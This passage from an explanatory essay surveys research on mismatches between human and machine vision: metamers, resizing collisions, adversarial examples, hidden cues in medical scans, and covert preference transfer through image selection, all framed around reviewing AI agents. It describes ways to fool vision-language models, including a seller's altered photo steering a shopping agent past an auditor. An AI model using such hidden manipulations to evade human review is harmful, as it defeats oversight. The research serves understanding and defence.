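Researchers can reduce these differences somewhat. Adversarial training and changes that reduce aliasing inside a network made metamers easier for people and other models to recognize, though still harder to recognize than natural stimuli. Generating metamers that match several networks at once can also help, according to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025).

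People might have personal invariances too. If so, a metamer of one person's visual system could look like noise to everyone else, and the results would apply to recognition systems in general rather than show a difference between people and machines. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this directly, because nobody can compute a person's metamers from their brain responses. They mainly argue that training and design changes removed a good part of the models' invariances, so a system can recognize things without having so many of them.

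*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way around this obstacle. Its method starts from a photograph rather than noise and alters it along directions taken from three stages of a network. After each comparison, the method uses the participant's answer to set the size of the next change, until it finds the smallest change the person notices. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because Kamao's team tested whether people noticed a change at all, while Feather's tested whether they could still name what they saw.

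### Natural images with similar encodings

A person would never confuse a photograph of a dog with noise, but an agent is unlikely to encounter this kind of noise on a web page. Natural images that look different to people but have similar encodings would be more worrying.

Many vision-language models have used the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 finding by Tong and colleagues that two images with similar meanings but different visual details can have very similar CLIP encodings. DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions, gives the same two images clearly different encodings. Tong's team called these pairs "CLIP-blind pairs" and also found that vision-language models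 struggled with simple questions about counts, colours and viewpoints.

Training on captions is a likely cause, because captions describe a picture as a whole. "A settings page" describes a screenshot equally well whether notifications are switched on or off, so an encoder that learns from such captions has little pressure to represent the position of the switch.

Similar encodings can still be told apart, though. Suppose an encoder represents two screenshots as (100, 0.1) and (100, 0.3). The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is above 0.99999, yet a program that reads the second number can tell them apart every time. A language model will do so only if it has learned to use that number.

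The results of Gong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's encodings contain some details that are hard to use. In one test, a version of CLIP counted objects in computer-generated scenes by choosing the text description that best matched each image, and it was right 19 percent of the time. A simple classifier trained on the same encoder's output reached 41 percent, so the output contained more information about the count than the text matching used.

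Gong's team then adjusted CLIP's encoder so that it would also give different encodings to images that DINOv2 encodes differently. A second term in the training objective kept the new encodings close to the old ones, so that existing language models could still use them. The same two scores rose to 21 and 50 percent. The adjustment helped with details that CLIP had represented poorly, but counting remained difficult.

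### What is known about complete vision-language models

Two of the ten visual models in the 2023 experiments were CLIP encoders, and people were also worse at recognizing metamers from these encoders' late stages. A classifier can discard everything except the category, and CLIP's last stage condenses the image into a single vector. A complete vision-language model may keep more, because it usually passes many visual tokens to its language part and has to answer questions about any detail. But merging tokens can remove details, as the averaging in Gemma 3 does.

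Recent work has taken the method in several other directions. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, applies it to graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items. But none of the metamer experiments described here generated metamers of a complete vision-language model and asked people to recognize them, so the gap that Feather and colleagues measured may be quite different in size for the models behind today's agents.

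*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), however, provides firm evidence of exact collisions in complete models. It presents pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach the model as identical data, because resizing removes the differences between them. If software halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring columns, making one column brighter by 40 levels and its neighbour darker by 40 leaves the average unchanged. For the bicubic filter, which blends more columns, the paper reports that changes in the proportions +1, −3, +3 and −1 across four neighbouring columns also cancel out. Repeating the pattern over several rows produces a mark that is visible in the original image but absent from the smaller copy.

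In one pair, the first image has three marks and the second has two. The construction worked in all 15 attempts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and all 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, two open vision-language models. The two images had exactly equal decision scores in all 18 pairs for which the team measured them. None of the 147 control attempts, such as those with patterns that don't cancel out, produced a collision.

A model cannot tell the images in such a pair apart by reasoning. Suppose it accepts the statement "there are three marks", which is true of only one of the images, with a probability of 70 percent. That probability must be the same for both images, so the model is right 70 percent of the time on one and 30 percent on the other, an average of 50 percent. Longer reasoning or a request to look again may change the 70 percent, but not the average. Only a different image, such as a sharper crop, can raise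 the average.

These collisions come from preprocessing, so they don't tell us which differences the networks have learned to ignore.

### From constructed pairs to an agent's mistakes

A single pair like this proves that a system discards information people can use. It doesn't show how often an agent makes mistakes for that reason, because every system that compresses its input represents some different inputs identically. For example, two pixels with 256 brightness levels each can form 65,536 combinations, but their mean can take only 511 values, so each value represents about 128 combinations on average. The important questions for oversight are how often this happens with inputs that agents actually receive, and whether the lost difference affects the action.

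None of the evidence so far answers that:

- Model metamers come from an optimization that starts with noise. Feather and colleagues note that it may not sample evenly from all the stimuli that match, so the metamers they generated don't reveal how many natural images match one another.
- Tong's pairs are natural images, but the researchers selected them because their encodings were similar. Errors on such pairs can't show how common the pairs are.
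- The exact collisions need a suitable resizing ratio. Of the 20 configurations that Cakiroglu and colleagues examined, 17 allowed their construction, all with whole-number ratios, and natural images rarely arrive at the right size. When the team resized 200 benchmark images to fit, they could make 48 pairs, and only 8 had clearly legible marks.

The metamer results do weaken one inference that reviewers are likely to make. Say an agent sorts a photograph into a folder called "dogs", and the reviewer opens it and sees a dog. They agree on the label, but if the model resembles those in the 2023 experiments, its late-stage activations could be nearly the same for an image that the reviewer would call noise. The agreement shows that the photograph is in the right folder, but not that the model relied on the ears, the fur or anything else the reviewer noticed. It is therefore only weak evidence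 about what the agent will do with an unusual photograph. (A good metamer score wouldn't settle this either. A model that simply copied its input would pass the test without recognizing anything.)

A reviewer can investigate a particular mistake without access to the model's activations. Suppose an agent reports that notifications are off when the screenshot shows them on. The reviewer can make a copy of the screenshot that differs only in the switch, then ask the model the same question several times about each version. If the answers change with the switch, the model can see it, and the mistake probably arose somewhere else. If the answers don't change, the detail may have been lost before it reached the model, or the model may have received it and failed to use it. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that these two failures look the same from outside the model.

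A closer view can help here, but only if it shows the right part of the image. Cakiroglu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge steps in the solution of visual problems, using 1,280 natural test items. More reasoning and instructions to re-examine the image each made almost no difference on average. Giving the model a sharper crop without knowing which part of the image mattered made its judgments 2.1 percentage points worse. When the team used the correct answers to choose the best of ten crops, the judgments improved by 3.5 points. An agent working alone doesn't have those answers, but a reviewer who has spotted the switch knows where to zoom in.

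## What can look the same to people but different to a model?

A reviewer who knows where to look can zoom in on a switch that the model missed. Zooming in helps less when the model responds to something people can't see or interpret, like the faint pixel pattern x₃ in the toy example. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, where a change too slight to affect people's judgment changes the model's answer.

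### How many tiny changes add up

Finding an adversarial example is a constrained optimization problem. Call the original image *x* and the wrong answer *t*. The model's loss, L(*x*′, *t*), is a number that falls as the model becomes more inclined to answer *t* for the changed image *x*′. The task is to find the *x*′ that

minimizes L(*x*′, *t*), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how large the change is, and ε is the limit on it. The ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ norms are both common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 8 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change in one place if the rest of the image stays nearly the same.

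Neither norm measures how visible a change is. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing every value by one level gives an ℓ₂ norm of √150,528, or about 388, although hardly anyone would notice. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a smaller norm, 255, but might leave a visible dot.

A simple classifier shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose also that a photograph scores 200, and someone lowers every value with a positive weight by one level and raises every value with a negative weight by one level. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 1,505, so the classifier no longer answers "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total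 by about 4. A classifier can therefore be accurate despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when changes that are no larger are chosen to match its weights.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave somewhat like one when the input changes only slightly. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the calculus used to train a network can also be used to fool it. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and the same calculation applied to the pixels shows which way to change each one to increase the loss.

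### Where current models stand

In early work, researchers got image classifiers to mistake a panda for a gibbon and a cat for guacamole by changing the images in ways people couldn't see. Critics asked why the changes needed to be invisible, since someone who wants to confuse a camera can simply use a sticker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) argues that invisibility matters once people rely on a model to tell them about a picture in front of them. Someone who asks whether a news photograph is genuine sees an ordinary photograph and has no sign that the model is responding to something else.

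Zhang's team tested six commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They used only techniques known for about a decade and had no access to the models' internals. The team made hundreds of attempts to get the models to misidentify people or accept sexual images, and success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent. They did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

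In one scenario, a seller alters a product photograph so that a shopping agent recommends the product, and an auditor who later opens the photograph finds nothing unusual. Training the agent to be honest doesn't help, because it honestly reports what it perceived. Such images have limits, though. Even an attacker who fully controlled what the model saw could not make a model with access to live news name a living person when asked who died today, because no image would make that an honest answer.

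Images altered to mislead one model vary in how well they mislead others. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports consistently higher success than earlier methods on both open and closed models. By contrast, the benchmark *DecisionRobust* (2026) found that altered images had limited effect on some models that weren't used to make them, even when the images were made using several other models.

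Defences exist, but they are incomplete. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks can push the performance of standard models close to zero, and randomly transforming each image before the model receives it restores performance to about the level of models trained to resist attacks. So the weakness of the early classifiers persists in large commercial models, although the chance of success depends heavily on the model and the task. (People aren't completely immune to small, well-chosen changes either.)

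### Flaws in the model or real patterns in the data?

Researchers have two main explanations for adversarial examples. One is that they are bugs. On this view, a network trained on a limited set of images picks up quirks that don't hold for other images, and better training should gradually remove the problem. But *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, and may even get the same wrong answer from them. That would be surprising if adversarial examples were bugs, because separately written programs are unlikely to share one.

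Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to real but fragile patterns. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image.

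Suppose the shape of the ears has an average value of 0.8 and a fine texture in the fur has an average of 0.3, where positive values indicate the right class. If the permitted changes can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, the ears still indicate the right class at 0.7, but the texture now indicates the wrong one at −0.6. Both features help with ordinary photographs, and standard training rewards a network for using any feature that helps, whether or not people can see it.

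To test whether the fragile features are real, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained a standard classifier on the ordinary images.
2. They assigned each class a wrong label by a fixed rule. Under such a rule, every cat might get the label "dog" and every dog the label "frog".
3. They altered each image very slightly, until the classifier gave the new label.
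4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images with the new labels, then tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. A classifier that learned what people see would learn to call cats "dogs" and dogs "frogs", so it would score close to zero on ordinary photographs. The new classifier scored 43.7 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The animals labelled "dog" in its training set were visibly cats, so it must have learned to recognize dogs from the slight alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

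In a second version, the team chose each wrong label at random, and the new classifier scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for a classifier trained normally. On a set of larger photographs, the scores were 64.4 percent with the fixed rule, 87.9 percent with random labels and 96.6 percent with normal training.

The result may also explain why adversarial examples carry over between models. If the fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

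### How the explanation held up

The journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, and three of them bear on the central experiment.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of visible features, such as a little more blue in an image pushed towards "airplane". Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the randomly labelled set, it scored 23.5 percent on ordinary images, so visible features explain part of the 63.3 percent result. Trained on the set labelled by the fixed rule, it scored 6.8 percent, which is below chance. The 43.7 percent result is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3 percent result that models can learn from features people don't see.

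*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar effect without altering any images. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and trained a new classifier on those images with the first classifier's wrong labels. The new classifier scored 49.7 percent on ordinary images. Wallace argues that a model's mistakes carry information about what it has learned. A classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field "frog", and a second classifier can learn the association from that mistake. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this supports their view, because the second classifier could do well on ordinary images only if the features it learned from the mistakes were useful there.

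The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled one classifier while ten similar ones kept giving the right answer. Under an ℓ∞ limit, they fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time, but only 0.8 percent worked on a newly trained classifier, compared with 52.1 percent for standard adversarial examples. Nakkiran then used these alterations to repeat the experiment with the fixed rule. The resulting classifier scored 2.5 percent on ordinary images and gave the wrong labels paired with the visible content 75.9 percent of the time, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations.

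| Training images | Score on ordinary CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels (Ilyas and colleagues) | 95.3% |
| Altered to match random labels (Ilyas and colleagues) | 63.3% |
| Unaltered, labelled with another model's mistakes (Wallace) | 49.7% |
| Altered to match labels from a fixed rule (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% |
| The same, repeated under an ℓ∞ limit (Nakkiran) | 23.7% |
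| Altered to fool only one classifier (Nakkiran) | 2.5% |
| Guessing | 10% |

Nakkiran also showed that bugs can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A good classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 on a brightness scale from −1 to +1, but a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels could be fooled by changes of 0.01.

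Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. Their narrower claim is that useful fragile features exist and networks use them, so fixing bugs won't be enough. The replies don't refute that claim, but they weaken any suggestion that networks always prefer the fragile features. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard adversarial examples under an ℓ∞ limit, the new classifier followed the visible content more often (40.4 percent) than the fragile patterns (23.7 percent). Under an ℓ₂ limit, it followed the visible content less often (27.3 percent) than the fragile patterns (33.2 percent).

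Later work has questioned whether fragile features are useful across training methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on images that contained only fragile features and compared the results with training on natural images. In one test, a network trained on labels kept 64.5 percent of its usual accuracy, but one that learned by removing noise from images, without labels, kept only 14.1 percent. With robust features, both kept more than 85 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that work for a particular training method. This makes little difference to a reviewer, who still can't see the shortcuts a model relies on.

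*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that adversarial examples can arise from superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions to keep them separate. The features overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. If 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, activating all of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the signal for "dog", even though no dog is present. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, but an adversary can design one that does. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks easier. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so they don't claim that it is the only cause, and they note that no explanation is generally accepted. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects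 this account to the earlier one. On artificial data whose fragile features were known in advance, networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly those features, which left fewer features to pack in.

### Hidden evidence without an attacker

If models can use real patterns that people don't notice, they should sometimes do so on images that nobody has altered to fool them. Medical imaging is the clearest case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On data from outside the training set, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans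 and 0.81 on mammograms.

Clinical experts often can't tell a patient's race from such images, and Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks were using. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the distribution of diseases each gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race from cropped, noisy and degraded images, so the information doesn't seem to be confined to one part of the scan that a radiologist could learn to check.

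Some of the information may come from how hospitals take and process the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings affected the networks' predictions of race, partly because of differences in how the original data had been collected. Correcting for those settings also reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease in underserved groups.

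*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to detect disease use demographic information as a shortcut. A network that can be trained to predict race doesn't necessarily use race to detect disease, so this had to be tested separately. Researchers could correct the problem for the data a model was trained on, but the correction often didn't carry over to data from elsewhere.

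Hidden evidence can also enter through the choice of training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models*, made eight versions of each of 8,000 photographs that had captions written by people. The versions differed by crops of up to 2 percent per edge, brightness and contrast changes of up to 3 percent, and slight changes in colour and compression. A "curator" model then picked the version of each photograph that made the existing caption most likely. Companies that build training sets make similar choices when they remove near-duplicates.

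Kim's team had used text alone to train some curators to name the owl as their favourite animal, while others had no fixed favourite. The team then trained fresh copies of the same base model on the chosen images and asked them, without showing any pictures, to choose among eight animals. Qwen3-VL answered "owl" 39.1 percent of the time after training on the owl-preferring curators' choices, and 28.6 percent after training on the neutral curators' choices. The photographs, captions and training order were the same in both cases, and the team had screened out photographs and captions related to owls.

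In the three other models, owl answers rose by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, but the probability they assigned to "owl" rose more consistently. Chance differences between the selected sets don't easily explain the effect. The team also trained models on random choices for an equal number of photographs, and the model trained on the curator's choices showed the stronger owl preference in 235 of 240 comparisons. A preference for Ronald Reagan among eight US presidents also passed to three of the models.

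Kim and colleagues caution that they did not establish that the differences between versions are imperceptible. They used no human raters, and their evidence of similarity comes from CLIP encodings and from simple classifiers used to predict which curator had chosen an image. The classifiers were right about half the time for two of the models, which is chance level, and up to 59.7 percent of the time for Qwen3-VL. Someone comparing two versions side by side might well notice a crop or a change in brightness, but they wouldn't be able to tell what it conveyed, because nothing about a slightly brighter photograph of a fire hydrant suggests owls.

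The team planted the preferences and has not tested ones that arise naturally. The transfer did not meet the team's criterion in any of the four tests where the curator and the new model had different base models. When asked to name an animal without a list of options, the new models did not consistently produce "owl" more often. These experiments show that an ordinary selection step can transfer a preference, but not how often that happens in practice.

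### Why a careful inspection can miss the evidence

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort chest X-rays into urgent and routine. A radiologist closely examines the images behind 200 of its decisions and agrees with all of them. The agent may still have relied partly on faint traces left in the images by the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients. If the hospital starts using that scanner for everyone, the agent will begin marking healthy patients as urgent, and the radiologist could not have predicted this from what they saw in the 200 images.

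This is a different problem from models being easy to fool. An adversarial example requires someone to alter an input, so keeping altered files out would prevent it, and a reviewer has some chance of catching the wrong answer it produces. In the X-ray case, nobody altered anything and every answer the radiologist checked was correct, so neither filtering out altered files nor checking the answers would reveal a fault. Nakkiran's alterations don't correspond to anything useful in ordinary images, so they are evidence only that models are easy to fool. The relabelling experiment and the medical studies support the more troubling claim that a model can reach correct answers using evidence that people can't see.

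How much this matters probably depends on the task. When an agent reads 1,250 on an invoice, the visible shapes of the digits are enough, and a hidden cue would add little. A hidden cue could have more influence when the agent judges whether a photograph is genuine or a scan is urgent. None of these experiments measured how much today's computer-use agents rely on hidden cues in ordinary screenshots.

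Even without being able to see such a cue, the radiologist could look for it by comparing the agent's decisions across scanners and groups of patients. That requires records of which scanner produced each image, and it finds only cues that someone thought to test for. Asking for an explanation in terms people understand, such as a shadow on the left lung, may not help. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on fragile features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the model did.

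## Does removing one kind of mismatch remove the other?

Adversarial training has some success at stopping models from using fragile features, but it may leave them with excess invariance, just as the repaired model in the toy example still ignored the button's colour. In experiments on real networks, however, the same training can reduce excess invariance by one measure and increase it by another.

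### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It nests one optimization problem inside another:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ε of L(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for a training image, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for a change to the image. The loss L is high when the model gets the label wrong, and E is the average over the training set. The inner maximization searches for the change within the limit ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Feather and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a marmot. The inner step alters the photograph until the network labels it "cobra", and the outer step trains the network to label the altered photograph "marmot". Both steps repeat throughout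 training, so each new attack is computed against the network's current weights.

This changes which features are worth using. In the earlier example of the ears and the fur, the fur's texture pointed to the wrong class after the worst allowed change, so a network trained on images changed this way does better if it ignores the texture.

Neither step pushes the network to use features it already ignores. If the ears are enough to identify every cat in the training set, the network can keep ignoring the whiskers, eyes and tail. A picture that resembles a cat only in its ears might then produce the same activations as a picture of a cat.

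### What adversarial training does to metamers

Feather and colleagues generated metamers for five adversarially trained image networks. In every case, people recognized these metamers significantly more often than those of the standard network with the same design. Networks trained on random changes of the same size showed no such benefit, so exposure to noise doesn't explain the improvement. Smoothness doesn't fully explain it either, since the smoothness penalty described earlier helped less than adversarial training did.

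Hearing networks also improved, but how much depended on where the team applied the changes. Altering the cochleagram during training produced more recognizable metamers than altering the sound wave. One of the five networks trained on altered sound waves showed no significant gain.

Other models also recognized these metamers more easily, which suggests that the training removed some peculiar invariances and didn't just replace them with new ones. But for every network, people still recognized late-stage metamers less often than natural images.

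So reducing one mismatch can reduce the other, but the most robust network doesn't necessarily have the most recognizable metamers. Across 26 visual models, robustness and the recognizability of final-stage metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between networks with adversarial training and networks without it. A large gap between two groups can produce a high correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. The 17 hearing models gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.63.

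Feather and colleagues then looked at 25 visual models that had all undergone adversarial training. The models varied widely in both robustness and metamer recognizability, and the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not significant (P = 0.10). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with so few models a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6, and a moderate relationship is still possible. The result is good evidence, though, that a robustness score can't replace a metamer test. Neither can a score for coping with fog, blur or line drawings, since two common benchmarks of this kind had correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 with recognizability, neither significant.

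### Two equally robust networks

A comparison between two modified versions of AlexNet makes the point more directly. Neither relied on adversarial training for its robustness.

One version, LowpassAlexNet, reduces aliasing by filtering its internal maps before shrinking them, a step missing from many networks. The other, VOneAlexNet, has a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex. This front end uses fixed filters that respond to edges and stripes, and adds random noise to their output during training.

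The two models were about equally robust to adversarial examples, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet. But people found LowpassAlexNet's metamers much easier to recognize than the other model's. The gain was largest for metamers from the intermediate stages and small for those from the final stages. Filtering evidently preserved information in the middle of the network that the last layers still discarded.

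Someone choosing between these networks by their robustness scores would see no difference. Both had made similar progress towards keeping P₀ inside M, so that changes people can't see don't alter the network's answer. But they differed in how much of M₀ lay outside P, where stimuli produce matching activations in the network but people no longer recognize the object.

### When a model becomes robust to changes that matter

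Adversarial training also relies on the assumption that no change within the limit ε alters the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues examined what happens when that assumption fails.

Suppose a model reads white digits on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. On a purely black-and-white image, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can affect its answer, so it is provably robust within that limit. If someone dims the stroke of a "1" from full brightness to 0.6 and draws a bar of brightness 0.4 across the top, a person sees a grey 7, but the model turns the bar black and answers "1".

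Tramèr and colleagues produced images like this from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A program took a digit, found the digit of another class that most resembled it after small shifts and rotations, and changed the first to resemble the second as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and the team compared these labels with the models'.

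The defended models did worse than an undefended one on the digits that people read differently after the changes. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the undefended network matched people's new labels 33 percent of the time, while a network adversarially trained to that same limit never did. When the program changed only a few pixels, typically about 25, the undefended network matched the new labels 80 percent of the time. A network adversarially trained under an ℓ₂ limit matched them only 27 percent of the time, even though those changes were outside the limit it was trained for.

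Even a mathematical guarantee didn't help. One published defence was proven to keep giving the correct test label for at least 87 percent of MNIST's test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 digits altered by the program, many of which people still read as before, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same even when it should have changed.

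A smaller ε reduces this problem but may not remove it. In these experiments, training against larger changes made networks worse at detecting meaningful ones, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues say this happens because the norm doesn't measure what people notice. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple has the same ℓ₂ norm as adding random noise that nobody can see, so a model that ignores every change of that size will also ignore the replacement.

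The invoice is an even clearer case. Suppose that turning 1,250 into 1,280 changes ten pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so the ℓ₂ norm of the change is √30 × 255, or about 1,400. Changing every value in a 1456 × 819 screenshot by one level gives a larger norm, about 1,890, though hardly anyone would notice. A model trained to ignore every change with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 1,890 would also have to ignore the altered payment.

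The ideal solution would be a distance measure that always places images from different categories further apart than images from the same category. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

A network can ignore such changes and still score well on a test set because some patterns are too robust, in that they predict the label in a tidy dataset but not in general. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes in brightness don't affect that count much. This explanation mirrors the one Ilyas and colleagues gave for fragile features. Rotating and shifting the training digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than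 the undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST, a dataset of small images of digits, because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust networks. They argue that the trade-off will affect photographs too, but they took measurements with human labellers only on MNIST.

### Why the two results are compatible

Adversarial training reduced excess invariance in experiments by Feather and colleagues, while Tramèr and colleagues found that it increased excess invariance. The two teams measured different things. Feather's team compared activations and placed no limit on how far a metamer could be from the original. Tramèr's team kept the altered inputs close to the original and looked only at the network's final answer.

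A variation on the digit model shows how a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it keeps the brightness of the bar as a number until its last step, when it answers "7" if that number is above 0.5. It still calls the altered digit a 1, but the number has risen from 0 to 0.4, so the altered digit and the original are not metamers at the earlier stage. Tramèr and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss previous work, which found it hard to produce different-looking images that give a robust network matching outputs just before its final decision. They say their own result implies nothing about a network's feature layers.

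The limits also differed in size. The largest ℓ∞ limit in Feather's adversarially trained image networks was 8 levels out of 255, or about 0.03, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 in the main digit experiments. Changing each value by up to 8 levels can't erase black text from a white page. It can erase text that differs from its background by 8 levels or less, but many reviewers would have missed that text anyway.

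The digit experiments are more familiar to a reviewer, because the important changes on a screen are often a digit, a tick or a minus sign. The metamer experiments are better evidence about natural inputs in general, because they used photographs and spoken words. Neither set of experiments shows how an adversarially trained computer-use agent would handle a screenshot.

### Training on human judgments

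Another approach is to ask people which differences matter. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Collecting enough of these judgments to train a large model would be expensive, so the team trained one model to imitate people and used it to produce the rest:

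1. They adjusted the encodings of an existing image model until it reproduced people's choices, including how uncertain people were, on a collection of object photographs.
2. They used this "teacher" to judge a much larger number of picture triplets from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection.
3. They fine-tuned other models to match the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for straying too far from their original weights.

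The improvement was greatest for comparisons between broad categories. Before the training, models chose the same picture as most people in 36 to 57 percent of these triplets, where guessing would score 33 percent. Afterwards they did so in 66 to 69 percent, more often than individual people, who agreed with the majority 62 percent of the time. The training also changed which things the models treated as similar. In one model, the encodings of lizards had been close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, they were closer to those of other animals.

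After training, the models scored 59 to 63 percent on finer comparisons within a category, still below the 66 percent agreement among people. One model already scored 63 percent before training, so it had little room to improve.

The trained models also did better on ordinary recognition tasks. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This gain is more relevant to an agent's work than the odd-one-out score, because the photographs are natural and a reviewer wouldn't expect the errors. We can't tell from it whether the models became harder to fool with small deliberate changes, or whether people would recognize their metamers.

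Human judgments are also an imperfect target. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context, that perceptions may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgment has flaws a technical system shouldn't always copy. For example, an agent that overlooks pale grey print wouldn't help a reviewer who overlooks it too.

### Learning to classify and learning what images look like

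Feather and colleagues suggested that generative training might reduce the mismatch that metamers reveal. A discriminative model learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given an image, while a generative model learns *p*(*x*), the probability of the image itself. In the earlier example of the delete button, a classifier could recognise the button from the colour red alone. A generative model has to learn what delete buttons look like, so it also needs to represent the picture of the bin.

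Comparisons between existing models can't settle this, because generative and discriminative models usually differ in size, design and training data too. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided the problem by training one network design on a mixture of both objectives. They used the identity

log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

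and gave the second term a weight α and the first a weight 1 − α, after rescaling them to have a similar influence on training. They trained networks at 11 values of α, from purely discriminative (0) to purely generative (1), and compared them with people on six tests.

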